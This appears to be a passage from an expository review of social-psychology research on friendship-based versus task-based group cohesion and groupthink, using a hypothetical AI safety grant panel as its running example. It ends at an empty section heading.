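# Friendship and shared work as bonds in the AI safety community, and their effects on decision quality

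## What are social-emotional and task cohesion?

Group cohesion is the tendency of a group to stay together. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1940s in dormitories, bomber crews, factories, sports teams and laboratories. Many distinguish two kinds, and most groups have some of each. Social-emotional cohesion, also known as social cohesion or interpersonal attraction, comes from members liking one another. Task cohesion comes from members' commitment to the work they do together.

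The two kinds of cohesion may affect decisions differently. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for the tendency of a cohesive group to seek agreement so strongly that critical appraisal suffers. A 1994 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of groupthink research found no overall harm from cohesion, but it found worse decisions when researchers defined cohesion more by liking and less by commitment to the task.

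The AI safety community is made up of researchers, funders, policy workers and organizers trying to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. It grew partly out of two overlapping social circles. One is the rationalists, who gathered around blogs, especially LessWrong, founded in 2009, to improve their reasoning. The other is effective altruism, a movement that began in Oxford at about the same time and whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. These origins raise the question of whether friendship or the work itself holds the community's groups together.

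A grant panel shows how the two bonds can come apart. Five people must choose ten research projects to fund out of forty applications.

- **High liking, high task commitment.** The five are old friends. Each has read all forty applications and badly wants the choice to be right.
- **High liking, low task commitment.** The five are old friends who look forward to the dinner afterwards. They have skimmed the applications on the train.
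- **Low liking, high task commitment.** The five hardly know one another, and two of them do not get on. All have read everything and will argue until midnight over the tenth grant.
- **Low liking, low task commitment.** The five are there because their employers sent them. They have skimmed the applications and would happily give up the seat.

We can't tell from these descriptions which panel chooses best, because the hard-working friends may judge each other's favorites leniently and the hard-working strangers may deadlock.

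### Festinger's definition and the quarrel over it

In 1950 the psychologist Leon Festinger defined cohesion as the "resultant forces" that keep people in a group. "Resultant" is a physics term for the sum of several forces, so a panelist who dislikes her colleagues may still stay because she loves the work. Mullen and Copper (1995), in *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, trace three such forces to a 1950 book by Festinger, Stanley Schachter and Kurt Back: liking for the other members, commitment to the group's task, and group pride, meaning the standing that members feel the group has. A panelist may stay out of pride, for example, because the seat impresses people.

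In 1951 Schachter went further, writing that "the consequences of increasing group cohesiveness are identical" whether cohesiveness rests on friendship, the activity or prestige. If so, the friends who skimmed and the strangers who read everything should behave alike, provided they are equally keen to stay on the panel. Mullen and Copper note that most later researchers more or less assumed this.

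Tziner (1982), in *Differential Effects of Group Cohesiveness Types*, revived an early objection that Neal Gross and William Martin had published in 1952. For example, members of an army high command may prize their places without feeling any personal attraction to one another. The group is cohesive if cohesion is defined as the desire to belong, but not if it is defined as friendship. Gross and Martin also pointed to correlations among three indices of cohesiveness, which ranged from .69 down to −.37. (A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and is negative when one measure tends to fall as the other rises.) If the three indices measured the same thing, they should have agreed much more closely.

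Tziner therefore divided cohesion into a socio-emotional type, in which being together is the goal, and an instrumental type, in which the group is a means to goals that members cannot reach alone. He included prestige in the instrumental type because the goal and prestige indices had correlated at .69 and because people may join a group for status. This makes instrumental cohesion broader than task cohesion. For example, a panelist who stays for a line on a résumé is instrumentally attached to the panel but may not care which applications win. For that reason, group pride is better kept separate.

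Schachter's claim can be checked against Back's 1951 experiment, in which members of small groups discussed stories they had written about a set of pictures. The more cohesive groups talked longer than the less cohesive ones when Back had built cohesion on liking (449 seconds on average against 412.5), but for less time when he had built it on the task (321 seconds against 415.5). Tziner's explanation, that friends talk because they enjoy it while people bound by a task want to finish, is plausible, but he offered it three decades later and gave no significance test for the difference.

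Tziner's other use of Back's data is weaker. He reads one set of scores as showing both that cohesive groups rejected their members' suggestions more and that friendship-based groups rejected them less, but these readings require the scale to run in opposite directions. Mullen and Copper's pooled analysis provides better evidence against Schachter. Of the three sources of cohesion, only task commitment independently predicted how strongly cohesion and performance were related.

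### How researchers measure cohesion

For a long time, most researchers measured only liking. Lott and Lott (1965), in *Group Cohesiveness as Interpersonal Attraction*, found that investigators generally accepted Festinger's several forces in principle but studied only one of them. The usual tool was sociometry, in which a researcher asks each member whom in the group they like or dislike most and maps the answers. Forsyth and Burnette (2010), in *Group Processes*, define the density of such a map as the number of ties divided by the number possible. If eight of the ten possible pairs on a five-person panel are friends, the density is .8, regardless of which panelists have read the applications.

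Questionnaires can measure more aspects of cohesion. Mullen and Copper sorted the items in earlier questionnaires by the source of cohesion they measured. They put "Gets along together" and "How well do you like your group" under liking, "Personal involvement in team activities" under task commitment, and "Sense of pride in belonging to group" under pride. They also counted "Satisfied with performance of group" as a task item, but members of a group that has just done well will agree with it whether or not they are committed to the work.

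The best-known instrument based on this distinction is the Group Environment Questionnaire, which Albert Carron, Neil Widmeyer and Lawrence Brawley published in 1985 for sports teams. For both task and social cohesion, it separates a member's own attraction to the group from that member's view of how united the whole group is, making four subscales. *An Introduction to Group Cohesion in Sport* (Carron, Brawley and Widmeyer, 2002) gives a sample item for each. The last column below adapts each item to the grant panel.

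| Subscale | Sample item for a sports team | Adapted to the grant panel |
|---|---|---|
| Own attraction, social | Some of my best friends are on this team | Some of my best friends are on this panel |
| Own attraction, task | I do not like the style of play on this team | I do not like the way this panel assesses applications |
| Group unity, social | Members of our team do not stick together outside of practices and games | Panelists do not see each other outside meetings |
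| Group unity, task | Our team is united in trying to reach its goals for performance | Our panel is united in trying to fund the best work |

Respondents rate 18 such statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Twelve are negative, like the one about style of play, so disagreeing with them counts as cohesion. The subscales are only moderately reliable. *Does the League Table Lie?*, a paper on a related sports questionnaire, gives their original Cronbach's alpha values as .64 to .76. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers within a subscale go together, with a maximum of 1. The subscale with the item about best friends has the lowest value.

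*Effects of different physical exercise programs on psychological stress and group cohesion*, a 2026 study of schoolchildren, used a youth version of the instrument with eight task items and eight social ones. This version keeps only the division between task and social cohesion because earlier work had found that young pupils could not tell questions about themselves from questions about the group.

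Carron and his co-authors stress that social-emotional and task cohesion need not rise together. One work team may agree on its objectives while in open social conflict, and a similar-looking team may get on well but have no common purpose in its work. Their example is the 1988 New York Yankees, whose players feuded publicly through a spring in which they won 22 games and lost 10. But these scores all measure perceptions, so a panel of five friends who skim applications may score high on task cohesion because they sincerely agree that they are united in trying to fund the best work.

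### How experimenters create cohesion

To study the effects of cohesion, experimenters have to create it, usually among strangers and in a few minutes. According to Lott and Lott, the typical method was to tell members of some groups that they would probably like each other and tell other groups the opposite. Back went further, basing some groups on mutual liking, others on the group's usefulness for reaching a goal, and others on its prestige. In field studies, researchers have instead let people choose their companions and staffed army units or factory crews accordingly. This method can make social-emotional and task cohesion hard to tell apart, since a soldier may choose a comrade because he enjoys his company or because he thinks he is competent.

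Laboratory experiments on cohesion also seldom separate friendship from shared work. Mullen and Copper had four judges rate how much each published procedure would engage liking, task commitment and pride. The three ratings correlated at .489 on average, so a procedure that looked likely to raise one often looked likely to raise the others. The judges also agreed much more about liking (an average correlation of .836) than about task commitment (.604).

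### Mission commitment and group identification

Two other attachments are easy to confuse with task cohesion, and both are common in a field with a cause. One is mission commitment, which is dedication to a broad aim such as preventing an AI catastrophe. All five panelists may sincerely hold that aim and still find reading applications a chore. The aim also gives them little reason to stay on this panel, because they could pursue it elsewhere. Mullen and Copper made a similar distinction when they classed an item about commitment to the wider organization as "other" rather than under any of the three sources of cohesion.

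Group identification is seeing oneself as a member of a group, and it can exist without friendship. Forsyth and Burnette describe an experiment in which researchers regularly reminded people working in isolation that they belonged to a group. These people came to accept the label and felt bad when they heard that their group had performed poorly, even though they had no shared activity or companions. Similarly, someone may identify as an effective altruist or an AI safety worker and take criticism of the group personally while knowing few of its members.

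### Janis's theory and three different outcomes

Janis developed his theory of groupthink in the 1970s from case studies of American policy failures, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. He held that cohesion was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. In his account, the group also had to have structural faults and be under stress. The structural faults could be isolation from outside opinion, a leader who pushes a favorite option, no methodical way to weigh alternatives, or members with similar backgrounds and ideologies. The stress could come, for example, from an outside threat with little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or from a recent failure that had shaken members' confidence.

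A finding that cohesive groups decide no worse on average does not refute Janis, because his theory predicts groupthink only when cohesion is combined with other conditions. He would expect trouble among the five friends who have read everything if the chair opened by naming her ten favorites, nobody outside the circle had reviewed the applications and the money lapsed at midnight. If the same friends had outside reviewers, scored the applications privately before discussion and had a month to decide, he would expect no groupthink.

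In *Group Cohesiveness in the Industrial Work Group*, Seashore (1954) surveyed 5,871 workers in 228 groups at a machinery plant. Members of the cohesive groups differed less from one another in output, but these groups were further from the plant's normal output, some above it and some below. Seashore concluded that cohesiveness determines how much influence a group has over its members, but not necessarily the direction of that influence, though he studied output rather than decisions.

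Research on groupthink often conflates three outcomes that need separate measures. Symptoms of groupthink are signs of the process, such as a panelist keeping quiet about her doubts or the others pressuring her when she speaks. Decision quality is how well the group searches, weighs and chooses, judged by its procedure or by the correctness of its answer. The panel could be judged on whether it compared all forty applications, or on how many of its ten choices independent experts would also have made. Group performance is a broader measure of how much or how well a group produces. A panel that gets through forty applications in an hour has performed well by one measure but may have chosen badly. In the studies that Mullen and Copper pooled, performance included basketball results, marksmanship scores and profits in business games.

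These outcomes can differ within a single experiment. Turner, Pratkanis, Probasco and Leve used group labels to create cohesion and also threatened members' self-esteem. The combination produced the poor decisions that Janis's theory predicts. In the members' own reports, however, cohesion and threat each affected some of the symptoms separately, and combining them had no extra effect. Asking members how the discussion went would therefore have given a different picture from grading their decisions. Labels may also work through group identification more than through friendship.

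### Reading the effect sizes

Studies of cohesion report the strength of their results in two main forms. The first is the correlation r. Suppose 200 grant panels are split in half by how cohesive they are, and separately in half by how well they chose. If 62 of the 100 more cohesive panels are in the half that chose better, compared with 38 of the 100 less cohesive panels, r is .24. Mullen and Copper found a close average correlation of .248 between cohesion and performance, and they call it small.

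The second form, d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around their average. If panels of strangers pick an average of 7 strong applications out of ten, panels of friends pick 6, and the standard deviation in each set is 2, then d is (7 − 6) / 2, or 0.5. For two sets of equal size, a d of 0.5 corresponds to an r of about .24, so the two examples describe effects of the same strength. Neither number shows what caused what. For example, panelists who have chosen well together may like each other more afterwards.

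## Do groups of friends make worse decisions than groups united by a task?

They may, but the evidence is limited. Most of it comes from laboratory experiments in which students solved invented problems, and hardly any of those experiments compared a group of friends with a team committed to its task.

The main support is a meta-analysis by Mullen, Anthony and colleagues (1994), *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making*, which pooled tests of Janis's groupthink theory to see whether more cohesive groups make worse decisions. Esser's (1998) review of groupthink research, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, counts nine studies in the pool, all from laboratories.

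Overall, cohesion had no significant effect on decision quality. Liking was associated with worse decisions, and task commitment and group pride with less harm. More cohesive groups also made worse decisions when they had a directive leader, one who presses a favored option on the group, and as group size increased. Mullen and colleagues concluded that liking appears to be the part of cohesion critical for groupthink.

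On this reading, a grant panel is most at risk of deciding badly when it is large and full of friends and its chair announces her favorites at the start. In a small panel whose members barely know one another but care about the grants, unity should do little or no harm to the decisions.

### How the meta-analysis links liking to harm

The result about liking comes from comparing different experiments, not from comparing groups of friends with task-minded teams directly. For each experiment, a meta-analyst calculates how much better or worse the more cohesive groups decided than the less cohesive ones. She then rates how far each experiment's version of cohesion involved liking, and checks whether cohesion did more harm in the experiments with higher ratings. Those experiments may also differ from the others in many other ways.

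Suppose one experimenter recruits panels of eight, some made up of friends and others of strangers, and the friends pick worse applications. Another experimenter uses panels of three, promises half the panels a prize for the best list, and finds that the prize makes no difference. Across the two experiments, worse decisions are associated with both liking and larger panels. Even if each experimenter assigned people to panels at random, panel size was not randomly assigned between the experiments.

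Group size is a realistic concern here, because Mullen and colleagues found that it also mattered. Nine experiments are too few to separate the effects of size, leadership and liking well. An ordinary correlation across nine points must reach about .67 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Meta-analytic tests can detect weaker patterns because they account for the number of people in each study, but one or two unusual experiments can still produce the whole pattern.

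Experimenters also scored decisions in very different ways. In one task Esser describes, groups rank the items left after a fire at sea by their value for survival, with an expert ranking as the right answer. In another, groups suggested ways for a university to recruit students, and five raters judged the suggestions. Agreement among the raters averaged between .50 and .76, depending on what they were rating, so a group's score depended a good deal on who rated it.

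In *Beyond Fiasco*, a critique of groupthink theory, Aldag and Fuller (1993) judged a meta-analysis of support for the whole theory infeasible because the studies were few, varied in method and often had serious flaws. A year later, Mullen and colleagues pooled studies on a narrower question, about one cause and one outcome. Pooling is easier to defend for a question like that, but they had to draw on the same small literature.

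### Friends, classmates and strangers with name tags

Experimenters have meant very different things by a "cohesive group", as in the studies by Flowers (1977), Courtright (1978), Fodor and Smith (1982), Leana (1985), and Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992, *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*).

| Experiment | How some groups became more cohesive | What cohesion did |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | They consisted of friends, while other groups consisted of strangers | Nothing detectable |
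| Courtright | The experimenter told members that they were compatible | Reduced disagreement when the instructions also discouraged argument; did not change the quality of solutions |
| Fodor and Smith | The group could win a reward for the best performance | Nothing detectable |
| Leana | Members had worked together in class for 15 weeks | Increased the sharing of information |
| Turner and colleagues | Members wore a group name and listed what they had in common | Worsened decisions when the group was under threat |

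Flowers came closest to testing friendship. She put students into groups of four, some made up of friends and others of strangers, and asked them to solve a crisis at a school. She had trained the leaders either to invite other people's views or to press their own. Each member held some information that the others lacked, so an observer could tell when someone withheld a fact. Groups whose leaders pressed their own views proposed fewer solutions and shared fewer facts. Groups of friends and groups of strangers did not differ, and Flowers suggested revising Janis's theory to "eliminate cohesiveness as a critical variable".

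That claim is stronger than her data support because, as Esser points out, Flowers did not assess decision quality. Her experiment is good evidence against the idea that friends keep information from each other, but friends may share as many facts as strangers do and then weigh them badly, for example by giving too much credit to the most popular member's suggestion.

Members of Leana's cohesive groups had worked together for 15 weeks, though some had presumably become friends as well. She gave each group 20 minutes to decide which employees a struggling company should lay off. Strangers censored themselves more than members of cohesive groups did, the opposite of what Janis's theory predicts. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, cites her work for the view that members of mature groups feel secure enough to challenge one another. Directive leaders again narrowed the discussion, and their groups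 tended to adopt the leader's solution even though members privately agreed with it less.

The results fit the pattern in the meta-analysis, since friendship made no difference in Flowers's experiment and a history of shared work helped in Leana's. But this is again a comparison between experiments, and the tasks differed. Leana's students also had practice at working together, which could help a group pool information whatever its members feel about each other or the task. Fodor and Smith's reward, which should have strengthened commitment to the task if anything did, had no effect. It may have been too weak, since a chance of a prize in a student experiment is very different from caring about the work.

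Moorhead and Montanari (1986) surveyed teams of business students after a competitive management simulation and estimated how each feature of a group affected the next. More cohesive teams reported less self-censorship and considered more alternatives, both contrary to Janis. Reviewers disagree about what the study found on dissent. Aldag and Fuller report that cohesion increased it, while Esser reports that cohesive teams discouraged it more. Esser says the scale measured discouragement of dissent, which would mean that a positive effect of cohesion indicates less dissent, and he is probably right. If so, members of cohesive teams felt free to speak but also felt some pressure to agree.

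### What happens under threat

Turner and colleagues found the clearest example of cohesive groups deciding badly. In their main experiment, 180 students worked in groups of three. Some groups received a name such as Barracuda, wore it on tags and spent five minutes listing what they had in common. The others received no name and listed their differences. The experimenters also told some groups that a camera was recording them and that instructors would show tapes of groups that worked badly together in classes on campus and at companies.

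Every group then worked on a factory problem in which an aging worker, Joe, slows down an assembly line. Hiring extra workers scored 1 out of 7, because the case materials ruled it out. Taking Joe off his station, the answer groups tend to settle on, scored 3. Rotating the workers every hour so that work did not pile up scored 7. The groups' average scores were as follows.

| | No threat | Threat |
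|---|---|---|
| Less cohesive groups | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| More cohesive groups | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Under threat, the cohesive groups scored about 1.5 points lower than the others, a statistically significant difference. Without a threat, they scored about one point higher, though that difference could be due to chance. Averaged over both conditions, the cohesive groups scored about 2.9 and the others about 3.1, so cohesion seems hardly to matter if you look only at the averages. The overall null result in the meta-analysis could hide opposite effects in the same way, which is one reason it doesn't prove that cohesion is harmless.

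What kind of cohesion the name tags created is less clear. The experimenters asked members how cohesive their group was and how much they liked the others, and the named groups scored no higher. A follow-up with 72 students again found no difference on those two questions, but it did find one on two longer questionnaires, which included items about how well members got along and whether they would socialize outside class. The procedure therefore seems to have produced some liking, but between people who had met minutes earlier and knew each other mainly as members of the same named group.

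Turner and colleagues think that members of a cohesive group under threat try to protect the group's good image. They tested this by giving some threatened groups an excuse for doing badly. These groups worked with background music playing, which the experimenter said would probably harm their performance. A trial with 40 other groups had shown that it did not. The groups with an excuse made better decisions than threatened groups without one. All the groups in this experiment were cohesive, so the result supports the explanation but does not test again whether cohesion itself affects decisions.

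Thompson, Kray and colleagues (1998) compared friends with people who were not friends, and also varied whether authorities treated the groups with respect. Friends cooperated more in a social dilemma, a task in which each person gains by holding back but everyone does better if all contribute. In an escalation dilemma, where a group must decide whether to put more into a failing course of action, highly cohesive groups that had received little respect were the most likely to persist.

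Disrespect from an authority resembles Turner's threat because both give a group a reason to defend itself. A panel of friends that chooses well in ordinary years might renew a failing project rather than admit a mistake when its funder publicly questions its competence, but a panel of committed strangers might do the same. Neither experiment included a group whose main bond was the task, so we can't tell from them whether friendship is worse than shared work in these conditions.

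### Varying friendship and task commitment together

Bernthal and Insko (1993), in *Cohesiveness without Groupthink*, compared the two bonds directly by varying both in a two-by-two design. The four kinds of group in the study correspond to the four grant panels. Members of groups with low social-emotional and high task cohesion, like the panel of hard-working strangers, perceived the fewest symptoms of groupthink.

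This design avoids the main weakness of the meta-analysis. All four kinds of group took part in the same experiment, so differences between studies in tasks or group sizes cannot explain the result. The result also suggests that task commitment does not simply cancel the effect of friendship, since the hard-working friends reported more symptoms than the hard-working strangers.

Bernthal and Insko's result concerns the groupthink symptoms that members perceived, which are a poor guide to decision quality. Members can report that they kept quiet themselves but can't see whether others did, yet Esser notes that groupthink questionnaires often ask about the other members. He also reports very low reliability for one of these questionnaires, the commercial Groupthink Index. Cronbach's alpha ranged from .02 to .46 within its eight symptom scales, so answers to questions about the same symptom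 were sometimes almost unrelated.

A group may also think it is more open to dissent than it is. Turner and colleagues cite Janis's observation, about the escalation of the Vietnam War, that a group may let a doubter raise objections as long as they do not shake its confidence. Its members can then sincerely believe that they tolerate dissent. In Turner's main experiment, members of cohesive groups said they felt more comfortable raising points that others might dislike, but the cohesive groups under threat made some of the worst decisions.

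The friends in Bernthal and Insko's study could therefore have reported more symptoms because they had more, or because they knew each other well enough to notice them. In the second case, friendship would make the problem visible without making the decision worse. Scoring each group's decision against an expert answer would have helped show which explanation was right.

### Friendship or group identification?

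Hogg and Hains (1998), in *Friendship and Group Identification*, raise a different objection to the 1994 reading. They distinguish friendship, which is liking for a particular person, from group-based liking, which is liking for someone as a fellow member and goes with group identification. Researchers usually lump the two together. An example of group-based liking is a panelist who likes a new colleague because he is "one of us" before she knows anything else about him.

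In an experiment with 472 people in four-person discussion groups, Hogg and Hains found that symptoms of groupthink were associated with group-based liking but not with friendship. This is evidence against the idea that friendship is the problem. It also bears on how to read the meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues. When an experimenter tells strangers that they are compatible, a meta-analyst will naturally classify the procedure as creating interpersonal attraction. But the strangers are not friends, and if they like each other at all, it is because someone has told them that they make a good group. The harm that the meta-analysis traced to liking may therefore come partly from identification with the group.

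Turner and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had found so little partly because someone asked to bring several friends to a laboratory may bring friends who don't see themselves as a group. If they are right, Flowers's null result shows only that friends without a shared group identity do no worse than strangers.

Hogg and Hains, like Bernthal and Insko, measured symptoms of groupthink, so their result has the same limits as a guide to decisions. The idea that groups decide badly because members want to protect the group's image also seems to conflict with another part of the 1994 analysis. It implies that group pride should be dangerous, but Mullen and colleagues found less harm where the definition of cohesion involved more pride. Both could be true if pride does harm only when something threatens it, but nobody in this literature has shown that.

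Historical cases offer some evidence that bonds other than friendship can lead groups to make bad decisions. Bertram Raven studied the Nixon White House during the Watergate cover-up, which Janis considered his best example of groupthink. Raven mapped who got on with whom and found little mutual attraction. The president's men instead shared loyalty to Nixon and an intense wish to belong to the inner circle. Janis replied that Raven had included too many people, twelve in all, and that the five who made the main decisions were on good terms at the time. Paul 't Hart took a similar view to Raven's of the Iran–Contra affair of the 1980s. He thought officials' strong ties to Reagan led them to do what they supposed he wanted.

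Clark McCauley reexamined eight of the decisions Janis had described and classed six of them as groupthink. All eight groups were cohesive, so cohesion could not explain why six showed groupthink and two did not. This fits Janis's claim that cohesion is necessary but not sufficient for groupthink, but it can't test the claim, because none of the groups lacked cohesion. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues rated ten historical decisions and found that structural and procedural faults strongly predicted the tendency to seek agreement, while cohesion predicted it only weakly.

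### The dispute over groupthink itself

Some critics would abandon groupthink theory altogether. Aldag (2022) argues that the theory is popular because it makes a good story, and that it has almost no research support. His most striking evidence comes from Park's *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables of the groupthink model* (2000). Park had participants play roles in a decision and tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Only two received significant support, and seven other relationships were significant in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

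If none of the 23 relationships existed, about one would still reach significance by chance at the usual threshold, so two successes are close to what chance would produce. Seven reversals are many more than expected by chance, and they suggest that some of what Janis saw as warning signs may be harmless or even useful. Park nonetheless concluded that the theory was partly correct, which Aldag finds remarkable. Aldag has the stronger argument about the theory as a whole. But Park tested the full set of causes, symptoms and consequences, so the overall count of results is weak evidence about how friendship compares with shared work.

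Aldag and Fuller explained in 1993 why earlier support had looked stronger than it was. Researchers often began with a famous failure and then searched for signs of groupthink, and people who know that a decision turned out badly tend to infer that the group made it in a bad way. Agreement and confidence are also common in groups that decide well, such as a panel that quickly agrees on an excellent application.

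Their critique also weakens the negative evidence. The experiments used only students, who made hypothetical or simulated decisions, often without a cohesive group and without the pressures that Janis described. A student who will never meet Joe and has no job to lose is under much less pressure than an official planning an invasion. If the experiments were a poor test of the theory, their failure to find an effect of friendship is weaker evidence about friends who run an organization together.

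Esser's 1998 review is more favorable to the theory of groupthink. He argues that the theory needs more research and that it is "too early" to pass judgment, since researchers had not yet agreed on how to create cohesion in a laboratory or developed reliable measures of many symptoms. He counts only eleven laboratory studies in 25 years, each of which tested some of the theory's causes against some of its consequences. He also accepts ten historical cases as well-documented examples, including the launch of the space shuttle Challenger.

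Esser largely agrees with the critics about cohesion, however. He finds that it does not strongly predict groupthink in the cases or the experiments, especially when it means mutual attraction. He writes that the pattern Mullen and colleagues found for liking and large groups "may exist". *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (1998) introduces the journal issue in which his review appeared. In it, Turner and Pratkanis remark that the contributors drew conflicting conclusions from the same evidence. Those who want to keep the theory and those who want to reject it disagree mainly about what to do with weak results.

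Both sides find more consistent results for leadership. Esser lists four experiments in which directive or power-seeking leaders produced the effects that Janis predicted, and one with mixed results. In *Testing the groupthink model*, for example, groups whose leaders promoted their own solutions discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Aldag and Fuller object that this is close to true by definition, because a leader who blocks discussion of alternatives will have a group that discusses few of them. The objection is reasonable for counts of facts and proposals, but weaker against the finding of Mullen and colleagues that cohesive groups with directive leaders make poorer decisions, since a group could discuss little and still choose well.

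Rejecting groupthink would not settle whether friends make worse decisions. They could do so without showing Janis's eight symptoms, for example by misjudging one another's competence. Aldag himself points out that researchers had documented pressure to conform long before Janis named groupthink. Janis could also be right about the Bay of Pigs even if friendship played little part in that decision.

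### How much confidence the difference deserves

The claim that liking is riskier than task commitment deserves low to moderate confidence. Two results favor it, and their agreement strengthens the case a little because they have different weaknesses. Mullen and colleagues examined decision quality but compared the bonds across different experiments, while Bernthal and Insko compared them within one experiment but measured perceptions rather than decision quality. But Flowers found no effect of friendship on how groups used information, and Hogg and Hains found that groupthink symptoms were associated with group-based liking rather than friendship. Mullen and Copper's finding that task commitment drives the link between cohesion and performance is consistent with a difference between the bonds, but better performance doesn't necessarily mean better judgment.

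It is perhaps a little more likely than not that a direct test would find friends choosing worse than equally committed strangers when a leader pushes a favored option or the group feels under attack. In calmer conditions there is little reason to expect a difference, and friends may do better if they share information more freely. A convincing test would vary friendship and task commitment separately, measure group identification, and score the decisions against answers the groups had not seen. It would also need people who had been friends for years and had something to lose, conditions that a short experiment can't create.

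## When does working with friends improve results?

Groups of friends tend to outperform groups of acquaintances when the task is to produce a lot, but the two do about equally well when the task is to find one good answer. Both findings come from research on group performance, a much larger literature than the one on groupthink. However, most of that research covers cohesion in general rather than friendship specifically, and much of it can't show whether cohesion led to good results or good results led to cohesion.

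### Cohesion and performance in 66 tests

Mullen and Copper pooled 66 tests from 49 papers, covering 8,702 people. More cohesive groups performed better in 61 of the 66 tests. The correlation between cohesiveness and performance averaged .248, but it varied a good deal with the kind of group.

| Kind of group | Tests | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sports teams | 8 | .537 |
| Military groups | 10 | .229 |
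| Other existing groups | 13 | .198 |
| Laboratory groups, cohesion measured by questionnaire | 12 | .156 |
| Laboratory groups, cohesion created by the experimenter | 23 | .223 |

A research team probably resembles the "other existing groups" more than it resembles a hockey team, so a correlation of about .2 is a better guide than the figure for sport. Two of the pooled studies come closer to research work. R. T. Keller found a correlation of .47 in a 1986 study of 32 project groups from research and development organizations. R. G. Gowda found a correlation of .10 in a 1988 dissertation on 41 computer programmers. Gowda's questionnaire asked mostly about liking, which might explain the weaker result, but both samples are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

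Cohesion can also make a group less productive. Mullen and Copper left two well-known experiments from the 1950s out of their main analysis because the experimenters had also manipulated how much the groups expected of themselves. In a separate analysis of those two experiments, cohesion raised performance in groups with high standards (r = .269) and lowered it in groups with low standards (r = −.291). This fits what Seashore found at the machinery plant. If a team of friends agrees that one paper a year is enough, its members may write less than they would among strangers.

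### How Mullen and Copper separated liking from task commitment

Mullen and Copper examined which component of cohesion (liking, task commitment or group pride) accounted for its link with performance. For each questionnaire study, they calculated the share of items that concerned each component. For each experiment, they used judges' ratings of the procedure. They then checked whether studies that scored higher on a component found a stronger link.

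The three scores overlap, so this comparison can mislead. For example, a questionnaire with many items about liking has less room for items about the task. If such questionnaires show weak links with performance, the cause could be the many liking items or the few task items. Mullen and Copper therefore predicted each study's score on one component from its scores on the other two, and used only the residual, which is the actual score minus the predicted one. If 60 percent of a questionnaire's items are about liking, and the predicted share is 45 percent based on its task and pride items, its residual for liking is 15 percentage points. The table shows how well these residuals predicted the strength of the link between cohesion and performance.

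| Component | Questionnaire studies | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .043 | .029 |
| Task commitment | .199 | .234 |
| Group pride | −.039 | .183 |

Only the .199 for task commitment in the questionnaire studies is clearly significant. The figure from the experiments is slightly higher, but it comes from fewer tests and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Like the 1994 groupthink analysis, this method compares studies with one another, rather than comparing groups of friends with groups of colleagues committed to the task. The questionnaire's task-commitment items also included satisfaction with the group's performance, so some of the apparent effect of task commitment may come from questions that partly measure success.

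Later meta-analyses have reported more favorable results for liking. Beal and colleagues (2003) found that liking, task commitment and group pride were each related to performance. Grossman and colleagues (2022), in *The team cohesion-performance relationship*, pooled 195 effects with a reported sample of 12,023. They found that task cohesion was more strongly linked to performance than social cohesion, and that group pride predicted performance better than they had expected.

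Grossman and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely a measure matches what a team does. Questions about the task match more closely than questions about friendship, and questions about behavior more closely than questions about attitudes. Part of task cohesion's advantage may therefore come from how it is measured. The statement "Our team works hard toward its goals" already partly describes performance, unlike "some of my best friends are on this team."

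Mullen and Copper's claim that liking among group members contributes nothing to performance no longer looks right, but their finding that commitment to the task matters more than liking has held up better.

### Does success make groups cohesive?

People who have just published a celebrated paper together will probably enjoy one another's company more than people whose project has failed. An outsider who then notices that the successful team is full of friends may credit the friendship for the paper.

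Researchers can test whether cohesion leads to performance or success leads to cohesion by measuring both cohesion and performance twice. Early cohesion should predict later performance in the first case, and early performance should predict later cohesion in the second. Mullen and Copper found seven studies with the necessary data, which gave them ten comparisons over periods of 9 to 270 days. The average coefficient was .505 for early performance predicting later cohesion, compared with .246 for early cohesion predicting later performance.

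The clearest example of performance predicting cohesion better than the reverse is Roger Bakeman and Robert Helmreich's 1975 study of ten teams in an undersea environment. Teams that performed well early on were much more cohesive nine days later (r = .717), but early cohesion was only weakly correlated with later performance (r = .133). Peter Dorfman and Walter Stephan found the opposite in 1984, with a stronger link from cohesion to performance (.300) than from performance to cohesion (.100).

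One of the ten comparisons contains an error that makes the gap look wider than it is. In a set of ten sports teams, early cohesion correlated at .77 with early performance, which correlated at .80 with later performance. Given those two figures, the correlation between early cohesion and later performance must be at least about .23, but Mullen and Copper list it as −.72 and include that value in their average. If the minus sign is a mistake, the average correlation between early cohesion and later performance rises from .246 to about .32.

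The correction also affects the estimates of how much cohesion and performance influence each other. These estimates account for the tendency of teams strong on one measure at the start to be strong on the other. The estimated effect of cohesion on performance roughly doubles, from .08 to .16. The estimated effect of performance on cohesion stays at .36, so it still appears to be the larger of the two.

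Mullen and Copper urge caution about these data and don't conclude that cohesion is only a result of success. In the laboratory experiments, the experimenter created the cohesion before the group did any work, and the more cohesive groups still performed somewhat better.

Later studies support the idea that team cohesion and performance influence each other, but differ on which effect is stronger. In *Modeling reciprocal team cohesion-performance relationships*, Mathieu and colleagues (2015) pooled 17 studies with repeated measures and found that cohesion and performance each predicted the other. They then followed 57 student teams through a ten-week business simulation. Cohesion predicted later performance more strongly than performance predicted later cohesion, and the link from cohesion to performance grew over the ten weeks. A second sample of students gave mostly the same results. In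 *Exploring the Dynamic Team Cohesion–Performance and Coordination–Performance Relationships of Newly Formed Teams*, 42 teams of three repeated a task ten times in two and a half hours. Cohesion predicted the next performance, which predicted later cohesion.

A history of friendship in a successful organization is weak evidence that friendship made it successful. Better evidence would include how close the members were before their first success and how many equally close groups failed.

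### Friends compared with acquaintances

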